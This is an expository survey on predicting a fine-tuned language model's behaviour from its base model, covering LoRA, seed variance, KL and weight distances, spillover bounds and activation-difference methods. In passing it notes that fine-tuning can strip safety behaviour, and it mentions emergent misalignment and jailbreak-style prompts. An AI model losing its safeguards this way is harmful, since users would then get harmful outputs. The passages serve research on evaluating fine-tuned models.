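# Predicting a fine-tuned model's behaviour from its base model

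## Fine-tuning, and the claim that a model will behave like its base

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training and don't change while people use it. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training that changes some or all of a finished model's weights, usually to fit the model to one job, such as drafting replies in a company's style or reasoning in Greek. Most organisations can't afford to train a large model from scratch, so they fine-tune one that somebody else has released.

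What testers learned about the base model sometimes still holds for the fine-tuned one. It is natural to expect this, since the extra training is small. Stating the expectation precisely requires a few terms.

### How developers build a model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. A huge body of text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, describes the training loss as a measure of how "surprised" the model is by the actual next token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The right answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and the stage can grow very large. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building an open model family.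 The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text they could handle.

A base model completes text, which is not the same as answering questions. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes how such a model might follow a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, because textbooks contain passages like that. The text is a reasonable continuation of the question even though it is useless as an answer.

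In instruction training, developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses, mark where the user's part ends and the response begins, and continue training the model on next-token prediction, computing the loss only on the response. Many then add preference tuning, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, or reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

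Instruction training is itself fine-tuning, but this section is mostly about fine-tuning that happens later, when someone trains a released model further on their own dataset. For example, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used 118,092 rows of mostly Greek text to get several released models to reason in Greek. That dataset is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

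### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight can move. The common cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a weight matrix $W$, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, $r$ (the rank) is their shared narrow dimension, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 16$, $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072, which is less than 1% of that.

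*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, follows the standard practice of starting $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the model is identical to its base before the first training step, and every later difference comes from training.

A small addition can have a large effect. Thinking Machines calculated that even a rank-1 addition to an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million trainable numbers, nearly ten times the 320,000 bits that they estimated a reinforcement learning run on some 10,000 mathematics problems could supply. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind when the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods can score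 alike and still leave weight matrices with very different structure.

### Runs, seeds and checkpoints

A run is one complete execution of a fine-tuning procedure, and it ends in one fine-tuned model. Every run has chance elements, and the random seed is a number that fixes them. In the Greek experiments, the seed set the starting values of $A$ and the order of the training examples. A run with a fixed seed still may not repeat exactly, because some operations on graphics processors can give slightly different results each time. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) states that rerunning with the same seeds reproduces the data exactly but not necessarily every weight.

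In *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, Luo, Wang and Tang (2026) define a fine-tuning task as a model $M$, a dataset $D$ and a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, including its randomness. They treat the resulting score $R$ as a random variable drawn from $P(R \mid M, D, \mathcal{A})$. A published fine-tuned model is then a single draw, so someone who tests it and reports what "fine-tuning on this data" does is making a claim about a whole distribution from one sample.

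Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model made partway through training. Two checkpoints from the same run are different models and may behave differently, so "the fine-tuned model" always means the model at a particular stopping point.

### Behaviour is a distribution over answers

Generating text introduces a separate source of chance after training. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's illustration, after the words "The study found that" a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so the same prompt can give quite different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary by concentrating the probability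 on the most likely tokens at low values and spreading it out at high values.

Testers can remove the randomness from a model's output by always taking the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. This makes results easier to repeat, but it hides how likely the other continuations were. A harmful continuation with a probability of 40% and one with a probability of 0.1% look identical under greedy decoding if some harmless continuation is more likely than either.

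A statement like "this model refuses dangerous requests" is shorthand for a rate. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model's answer to prompt $x$ has some property, such as being a refusal. The rate is the average of $p(x)$ over a set of prompts, and it depends on the model, the prompts and the sampling settings.

### Two meanings of "base"

Chan and colleagues and *Controllable AI* (2026) both use "base" for a model that has had only pretraining, which is probably the more common usage in research papers. Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing models, uses the term more broadly. In its *Model Cards* documentation, it asks uploaders to fill in a "base_model" field with whatever model theirs derives from, and its example is zephyr-7b-beta, which is already a chat model. Likewise, *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs that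 all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-trained.

Confusing raw pretrained and instruction-trained bases can invalidate a comparison. Suppose a firm fine-tunes an instruction-trained model, and a critic compares the result with the raw pretrained version. Most of the difference may come from the instruction training, which the firm didn't do. Tests also don't automatically carry over from one kind of base to the other. Chan and colleagues argue that findings about reasoning in raw pretrained models can't be assumed to hold for instruction-trained ones, because the two kinds of training optimise for different things.

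From here on, "base model" means the model that a given run starts from, whether raw or instruction-trained, and "pretrained model" means one trained only to predict text. (The second category is less clean than it sounds. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and worked reasoning into the middle stage of training the model they released as Olmo 3 Base.)

### The inference, in four premises

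The expectation that a fine-tuned model will behave like its base rests on an argument that people seldom write out:

1. The fine-tuned model is close to the base model.
2. Closeness of that kind implies similar behaviour.
3. Testers examined the base model well enough to know how it behaves.
4. Their tests cover the conditions that matter for the fine-tuned model.

Therefore the fine-tuned model will behave like the base model.

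The words "of that kind" in premise 2 matter because two models can be close in their weights, in the probabilities they give to tokens, or only in their lineage, and these kinds of closeness may not support the same conclusion. One version of the premise has a proof. In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) split the output of each layer of a fine-tuned model into what the pretrained layer would have given and a remainder due to fine-tuning. They proved that the relative size of the two parts bounds how far apart the two models' final internal states can be on a given prompt. If the remainder stays small at every layer, the outputs are similar. But the bound covers one prompt at a time, and computing it requires running the fine-tuned model on that prompt, so knowing only that the weights changed little isn't enough to apply it.

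Premises 3 and 4 are about the tests, and they could be false even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. For example, a thorough English-language safety test provides little evidence of how either model answers in Swahili.

The argument appeals to people partly because there is real evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of a model intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, found in synthetic tasks that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities and typically added a thin "wrapper" over them. *Controllable AI* similarly describes supervised fine-tuning as drawing out and formatting abilities more than teaching new ones. However, this evidence is about a model's capabilities, and the argument is about its behaviour. Jain and colleagues also noted that if a model's safe behaviour is a wrapper too, further tuning on a seemingly unrelated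 task may remove it. Emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, is a reason to take that worry seriously.

People can test the fine-tuned model itself, but they rely on the inference from its base when testing is expensive or the fine-tuned model doesn't exist yet. Regulation gives them another reason. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign must have independent outside evaluators assess a model for systemic risk unless it is "already proven comparably safe" or they cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The Code also relaxes some publication duties for models that count as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.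 To claim that status for a fine-tuned version of a tested model, a developer would need something like the four premises. By contrast, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card telling users that safety results apply only to the specific release and checkpoint, and that a fine-tuned model needs new evaluations.

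### Four things one might predict

Whether a fine-tuned model will behave like its base is really several questions, and a hypothetical example helps to separate them. Suppose a travel company fine-tunes an instruction-trained model on 5,000 past replies from its staff, and worries most that the model will make up refund rules. The base model makes up a rule in 4% of its answers to 500 test questions that the company's documents don't answer.

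The easiest forecast is whether the rate will change at all. The company also needs a forecast of the direction to know whether to be pleased or alarmed. Because the staff replies all sound certain, one might guess that the fine-tuned model will invent rules more often.

Forecasting the size of a change in behaviour is harder than forecasting its direction, and a method that gets the direction right can still be far off on the size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports a case in which a method forecast that an unintended behaviour would rise to 23.20% in one model. After fine-tuning, the rate was 63.40%.

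The remaining forecast is about spread: how far apart the results will be if the company repeats the run with different seeds. Imagine ten runs, of which eight end at 15% and two at 35%. The average is 19%, a rate that no run produced. For any single forecast $f$ of a result $R$ with average $\mu$, the expected squared error is

$$E[(f-R)^2] = (f-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R).$$

Here the variance is 64, so even a forecaster who knew the average exactly would have a root-mean-square error of 8 percentage points. Because the company will release only one model, it may care much more about the two bad runs than the average. Real runs can be just as lopsided. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got benchmark scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

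The spread across runs can change even when the average doesn't. If five of the company's runs ended at 1% and five at 7%, the average would still be 4%, but a report of "no change" would be wrong about every model the company could ship.

### "No change" is a forecast too

The claim that a fine-tuned model will behave like its base is a precise prediction and can be wrong like any other, though it is easy to mistake for a neutral position. For the travel company, the prediction is 4%, which taken literally means 4% on every run, apart from the noise of sampling answers.

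The no-change forecast also takes no extra work once someone has tested the base, so it is the baseline that any forecasting method has to beat. Suppose the base's rate of inventing refund rules is 4%, and a method forecasts 10% for the fine-tuned model. If the true rate is 15%, the method misses by 5 points and the no-change forecast by 11, so the method is an improvement. If the true rate is 5%, the method again misses by 5 points but the no-change forecast misses by 1, so the company would have done better to ignore the method. The method's error is the same in both cases, so the error alone is little help in judging whether a method is good.

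The baseline of predicting no change is much harder to beat for some behaviours than for others. On the Greek benchmark, the base model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos started from scored 77.2 and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5, so predicting no change would have been nearly right for that version. But base models reasoned in Greek in 0 of 1,000 recorded cases, while the released fine-tuned models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Predicting no change in the language of reasoning would have been almost completely wrong for Greek questions.

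## What it means for two models to be nearly identical

The argument that a fine-tuned model will behave like its base model depends on the two being close. They can be close in at least four ways. They can share a training history, have similar weights, give similar probabilities to the same answers, or have similar activations, which are the internal numerical states a model computes while processing text. Two models can be very close by one measure and far apart by another.

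### Shared history and weights

Every fine-tuned model shares its base's history, however much the extra training changed it, so shared history alone is weak evidence of similar behaviour. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) notes that reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, does not change a network's outputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with very different lists of weights. A fine-tuned model inherits its base's neuron ordering, so the two models' weights can be meaningfully compared by subtracting one list from the other.

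The usual measure of the difference is the L2 distance. If $\theta_0$ is the list of base weights and $\theta$ the list after fine-tuning, then

$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports this distance for both common kinds of fine-tuning. After 256 training steps, it was $3.5\times10^{-3}$ for full fine-tuning and $1.4\times10^{-5}$ for LoRA, which is about 250 times smaller. The change from LoRA was also harder to detect from the model's token probabilities, so weight distance does give some information about outputs.

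The rank of an update is the number of independent directions it uses within each weight matrix. A LoRA update of rank 16 can use at most 16. Full fine-tuning has no such cap, and *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) found an average effective rank of 888 across the 252 matrices of a 3-billion-weight model that had learned multi-step travel procedures. Even the best rank-128 approximation captured only 42.5% of the update's energy, which is the sum of its squared entries. Rank is separate from distance, so a tiny update can have a much higher rank than a huge one.

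A third weight-based measure, the loss barrier, looks at the models that lie between two others. Blend the weights in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, compute the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of the blend on some dataset, and compare it with the same blend of the two original losses:

$$B(\theta_a,\theta_b)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big(\mathcal{L}(\lambda\theta_a+(1-\lambda)\theta_b)-\big[\lambda\mathcal{L}(\theta_a)+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}(\theta_b)\big]\Big).$$

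If both models have a loss of 1.0 and the worst blend has a loss of 1.3, the barrier is 0.3. A barrier near zero suggests that the two models are in the same low-loss region.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barrier between pairs of LoRA-tuned language models grew with the length of training but stayed below 0.35 even when the models had badly overfitted. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 50 small transformers that each scored about 99% on the same task. The barriers between pairs, measured in accuracy instead of loss, averaged 0.556, so the worst blend of two networks was typically right less than half the time. The networks' neurons had not been matched up before blending, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. In fine-tuned language models, L2 distance doesn't reliably track the barrier.

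### Outputs

Users never see the weights, so for predicting behaviour it is more natural to compare the probabilities of answers. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the base gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ the same for the fine-tuned model. The total variation distance on that prompt is

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\frac12\sum_y\big|\pi_0(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)\big|.$$

The total variation distance between two models on a prompt is the largest difference in the probability they give to any kind of answer. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the distance is 0.03, their refusal rates on that prompt differ by at most 3 percentage points.

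Researchers more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the models agree exactly and has no upper limit. It also depends on which model comes first. The version above, "forward" KL, is large when the fine-tuned model has nearly stopped giving answers that the base model gave often. The two measures satisfy $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ (with natural logarithms), so a KL of 0.02 allows the probability of a behaviour to change by up to 10 percentage points.

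Both formulas are for one prompt. A figure for the whole model is an average over a set of prompts, and it depends heavily on which set is used. A travel company's model could match its base almost perfectly on customer emails and differ sharply on medical questions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that if the base is already ideal at some skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, then the loss of that skill equals the average KL on prompts that call for it, whatever the KL on the fine-tuning data.

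### Activations

For activations, the simplest measure is again a subtraction. At layer $\ell$ and token position $j$, the difference is

$$\delta_{\ell,j}=h^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j}-h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j},$$

where each $h$ is the list of numbers that one of the models computes at that point. The length of $\delta$ gives a distance. A looser test, which suits models without a shared history, asks whether some linear transformation would turn one model's activations into the other's.

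Two models can have nearly identical outputs without working in nearly the same way inside, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. In the family of models they studied, which includes ordinary language models, the network turns a prompt into a vector and compares it with one vector for each possible next token. Their construction shuffles the token vectors in a second model, moves the prompt vectors to match, and then lengthens the token vectors until both models are almost certain of the same answers. The KL divergence between the two models shrinks towards zero, yet no linear transformation connects their prompt vectors. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar internal representations among image classifiers that performed about equally well.

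This proves that such pairs exist but doesn't establish how common they are. A fine-tuned model inherits its base's internal layout, so a mismatch this extreme is probably rare between the two. Still, similar outputs on the tested prompts don't guarantee similar internals, and different internals could matter on an untested prompt.

### Which measure tracks lost abilities

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the measures directly. They trained a small network on two image tasks, sorting digits into odd and even and recognising clothes, and then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone. Fine-tuning made the network worse at recognising clothes, by an amount that varied from run to run. For each measure of change, they fitted a curve to see how much of that variation the measure explained ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

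| Measure of change from the base | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, on the digit task | 0.96 |
| Total variation, on the digit task | 0.80 |
| Weight change (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Activation change (two versions) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Some training runs moved the weights a long way without causing forgetting, while others caused forgetting after only a small movement. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning appeared to leave many weights unchanged only because the 16-bit number format rounded away small changes. With 32-bit numbers, no weights stayed unchanged, and the models performed the same.

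KL predicted forgetting less well in language models, where the same kind of fit gave an $R^2$ of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found an even weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL and the drop in performance on other tasks. In some of its comparisons, the model with the larger KL had not forgotten more. Output distance seems to be the best of these measures for predicting lost abilities, but in large models its predictions are rough.

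### Why a small change in weights can have a large effect

A linear model makes it easy to see why weight distance is such a poor predictor. Its output on an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$: multiply each weight by the matching input number and add up the results. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $d$, the output changes by

$$(w+d)\cdot x-w\cdot x=d\cdot x=\|d\|\,\|x\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $d$ and $x$. The effect depends on the overlap between the two directions as well as on the size of $d$.

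Suppose that fine-tuning has to raise the output on the input $(3,4)$ by 5. The smallest change that does this is $d=(0.6,0.8)$, which has length 1. On the input $(4,3)$, the output rises by 4.8, almost as much as on the training example. On $(4,-3)$, it doesn't change. On $(30,40)$, much farther from the training example than the other two inputs, it rises by 50.

In a linear model, gradient descent builds the change $d$ out of the training inputs, so it affects every input that overlaps with them. A random $d$ would probably have negligible side effects, because in a model with billions of weights it would be almost at right angles to any given $x$.

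In 2026, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved a version of this for non-linear models. They define spillover as half the average squared change in output on inputs that the fine-tuning wasn't meant to affect:

$$\mathrm{Spill}=\tfrac12\,E_x\big\|f_{\hat\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the weights after fine-tuning. The place of $x$ in the linear example goes to the gradient of the output, which describes how the output responds to a small movement of each weight. Each fine-tuning example supplies directions in which training can push the weights. For every combination of those directions, one can ask how strongly a movement that way would alter outputs on the other inputs. The weakest such response is the overlap, $\gamma$. With outputs on their original scale, the theorem states that

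$$\mathrm{Spill}\ \ge\ c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $r_0$ is the base model's error on the fine-tuning examples, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the greatest sensitivity of its outputs on those examples to the weights, and $c$ is a constant. Unless $\gamma$ is close to zero, a model can't learn the new examples without changing its outputs elsewhere.

Keeping the weights near their starting point doesn't get around this, because the proof already assumes they stay near it. Awasthi and colleagues tested this in small experiments. They pretrained models on 5,000 examples, fine-tuned them on a few relabelled ones, and measured the change on a second population of inputs. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base weights made the weights move much less, but spillover stayed large wherever the overlap was large. The models sometimes changed more on inputs far from the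 fine-tuning data than on nearby ones, as with $(30,40)$ above.

### How far small models speak for large ones

The theorem has demanding assumptions. It requires squared-error loss, plain gradient descent, and far fewer examples than weights. The gradients must change smoothly near the base, the examples must require reasonably independent changes to the weights, and the initial error must be small enough for the "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move and the model behaves almost like a linear one. Because $\gamma$ is the weakest response across all directions, the guarantee also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. Spillover counts every change in output, including improvements, so a lower bound on spillover is not a lower bound on harm.

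The experiments covered linear models, two-layer networks and a model with a single attention layer, all with inputs of 80 numbers. Language models normally train on a different loss and often on thousands of examples. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more detailed experiments to confirm the explanation for real language models.

Whether large models fine-tune lazily seems to depend on the training method. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation when training includes a penalty for moving away from the base weights. They note that earlier experiments without the penalty found that the approximation holds only in some cases.

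*Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) gives more direct evidence that direction matters in language models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust only 10,000 numbers in the LoRA matrices of a 1.5-billion-weight model. The base model scored 9.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. The trained model scored 9.8% when the 10,000 numbers were chosen at random, and 64.2% when they were the ones with the strongest and most consistent gradients. The well-chosen numbers moved only 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as the random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance determines the effect. Under supervised fine-tuning, the choice made little difference in most tests, because nearly any subset was pushed steadily in a useful direction.

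Springer and colleagues carry the geometry over to probabilities. For a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, the average KL on a set of prompts is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) records how sharply the model's probabilities respond to movement in each direction. Two updates of equal length can therefore have very different effects. They argue further that an update can start at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions and then bend towards them, because the gradient itself changes as the weights move. Under their conditions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this minimum by 16.

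Their test of the theory had mixed results. They fine-tuned two models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights on seven datasets and computed how much each weight change overlapped with the safety-sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, the overlap was higher for the datasets that made the models more harmful, with one exception. Under LoRA, one of the most common ways to fine-tune large models, there was no clear relationship. So direction probably matters in large models, but this way of measuring it doesn't work for LoRA.

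### One prompt in 10,000

Output distance has a weakness of its own, which comes from averaging. Suppose that the travel company's fine-tuned model answers exactly like its base except when a customer asks about a cancelled ferry, which happens in one prompt out of 10,000. On those prompts the base never invents a refund rule and the fine-tuned model always does. The total variation distance is 1 on the ferry prompts and 0 on all the others, so the average is

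$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times1=0.0001.$$

If two models differ on only one prompt in 10,000, the average distance between them is at most 0.0001, because the distance on a single prompt can't exceed 1. By this measure the models are almost indistinguishable. But if one of them invents a rule on each of those prompts, a company that uses it to handle a million prompts a day would send out 100 invented rules a day.

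KL is more sensitive but has the same problem. If the probability of inventing a rule on ferry prompts went from 0.1% to 99.9%, and nothing else about the answers changed, the forward KL would be about 6.9 on those prompts and 0.0007 on average. If the fine-tuned model gave the base's usual answers a probability of exactly zero, the KL would be infinite, but a test would reveal this only if it included a ferry prompt, and a random sample of 1,000 prompts would include none about 90% of the time. "Nearly identical on average" is a much weaker claim than "nearly identical on every prompt", and people need the stronger claim to rule out rare, serious failures.

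### Reading the difference in activations

Comparing two models' activations may reveal some differences that rarely come up in conversation. Fine-tuning can shift a model's internal states on every text it processes, even when the shift hardly affects the answer.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, a method built on this idea. It needs access to the internals of both models but not to the fine-tuning data. It first runs both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averages the differences over the texts. This gives five vectors, one per token position.

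The researchers then translate the vectors into words with a technique called Patchscope. They give the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, and insert a scaled-up difference vector at the end, where the model has to continue the pattern. The tokens with the highest predicted probability are a rough translation of the vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training.

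The method also uses steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generates text. The researchers used the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. They asked steered models for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers wrote about "a cozy cat coffee", and one trained on risky financial advice gave advice on tripling risk.

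To test whether these clues were informative, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had been trained for. The agent could also send five prompts to both the base and the fine-tuned model. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases, while an agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Finding the details was harder. The agent with the clues scored at least four out of five in 30% of cases, and the chat-only agent did so in 1%.

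Minder and colleagues warn that these results may make the task look easier than it usually is, because their test models were trained on very uniform data. When every example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by adding a constant shift towards baking to its activations. They tested this by replacing that part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect from overfitting.

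Broader training left much fainter traces. Ordinary chat training left few or none, and every agent failed when the narrow data was mixed with an equal amount of web text, though in one small model the mixing also weakened the false facts being taught. A clear trace is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning changed something, but finding no trace is only weak evidence that it didn't.

### How much fine-tuning contributes to one answer

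TuCo, short for "tuning contribution", is calculated for a single prompt, whereas the Activation Difference Lens averages over thousands of texts. TuCo builds on the layer-by-layer split that Nuti and colleagues used in their proof about final internal states.

The calculation runs the prompt through the fine-tuned model. At each layer, it also feeds the same incoming state to the corresponding pretrained layer. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining part, $P_\ell$, and the fine-tuned layer's output minus $P_\ell$ is the fine-tuning part, $T_\ell$. Adding up each part over all layers, at the prompt's last token, gives

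$$\mathrm{TuCo}=\frac{\big\|\sum_\ell T_\ell\big\|_1}{\big\|\sum_\ell P_\ell\big\|_1+\big\|\sum_\ell T_\ell\big\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the fine-tuning total has size 10 and the pretraining total has size 30, TuCo is 0.25. It measures how much fine-tuning contributes and leaves open whether the contribution is good or bad. Contributions from different layers can also cancel out in the sum.

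Nuti and colleagues checked that the fine-tuning part influences behaviour by making it up to 25% stronger or weaker at every layer. In a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, strengthening it by 25% raised agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. TuCo, their measure of fine-tuning's influence on a response, was clearly higher on chats than on excerpts of web text, which resemble pretraining data, in eight of the nine models they tested. It fell on prompts designed to get around safety training. Because the influence of fine-tuning varies from prompt to prompt within a single model, one overall distance from the base model can't describe it.

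TuCo can also give a different result from a simple comparison of final states. In one experiment, Nuti and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model prompts with a growing number of example refusals, followed by a harmless question. As the number of examples grew, the final states of the pretrained and fine-tuned models at first moved closer together, while TuCo rose, meaning that fine-tuning contributed more to the computation.

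## What a fine-tuned model keeps from its base

Distance measures describe how far fine-tuning has moved a model, but not which behaviours it kept. A more direct test is to fine-tune two base models on each of two datasets and compare the four resulting models. If models with the same base mostly behave more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data, that is strong support for predicting a fine-tuned model's behaviour from its base.

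### Swapping the data between two bases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran this test on cognitive biases, the systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists find in people. They measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to paired prompts. In the test for anchoring, one prompt asks a manager what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. A model that picks a higher share after the second prompt is anchoring on an irrelevant number. Scores run from -1 to 1, where 0 means no effect, a positive score means the model shows the human-like bias, and a negative score means it shows the reverse.

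The two bases, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, were raw pretrained models. Their developers had originally fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of dialogues, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base on both datasets, using LoRA and three seeds per combination, which gave 12 models. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 so that the two datasets were about the same size.

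The clearest result was for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. These are the scores on logically valid arguments:

| Base | Before fine-tuning | After Tulu-2 (three seeds) | After Flan (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | -0.14, -0.26, -0.20 | -0.31, -0.31, -0.06 |
| T5-11B | -0.03 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

All six OLMo models ended up negative and all six T5 models positive, whichever dataset they had trained on.

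Most of the other biases were much less consistent. On negativity bias, three OLMo models that differed only in their seed scored -0.03, -0.68 and 0.10. To compare all 32 biases together, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and tested whether the points grouped better by base or by dataset. Their main measure, the silhouette score, is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping by base scored 0.104, by dataset 0.028 and at random 0.014. The order was the same for six publicly released models that other teams had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

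So the base mattered more than the instruction data, but the groups overlapped heavily (silhouette score 0.104). The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of their pretraining data. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are more alike, but with three models per base, there are only ten ways to split the six into equal groups. Chance alone would therefore produce the split by base one time in ten.

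The "before" column of the table is the more serious problem for anyone hoping to forecast behaviour. Neither base had a belief bias that the researchers could distinguish from zero, and the small scores they did have pointed the opposite way from the results. Someone who tested both bases carefully would have predicted no bias in either. The useful information was *which* base a model came from, and the only way to learn what that implied was to look at other models fine-tuned from the same base. (A shared base also seems to matter in subliminal learning, where a trait passes between models through unrelated-looking data.)

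Itzhak and colleagues attribute the pattern to a latent bias that the model acquires in pretraining and that fine-tuning brings out. They may well be right, but a bias that doesn't show in the base model's answers is little help to a tester who has only those answers.

### How much the pretraining seed matters

An older experiment compared bases that were much more alike. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of BERT, a small Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. The copies differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy several times with different seeds and counted how often two of the resulting models gave the same answer to a test question.

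One of the tests, HANS, measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Many of its examples are meant to mislead models that rely on shared words. For instance, "the doctor thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the doctor". Fine-tuned models agreed on 92.2% of HANS examples when they shared a pretraining seed and on 88.1% when they didn't. Changing the pretraining seed therefore raised the rate of disagreement by about half, from 7.8% to 11.9%. On the misleading examples alone, agreement was 88.3% with the same pretraining seed and 81.9% with different ones, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on that seed.

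On questions similar to the fine-tuning data, the gap in agreement was usually only one or two points. This makes sense, since fine-tuning teaches every model the same answers to these questions and leaves more room for inherited differences elsewhere. Models fine-tuned from two different bases can therefore behave alike on in-distribution tests but differently out of distribution.

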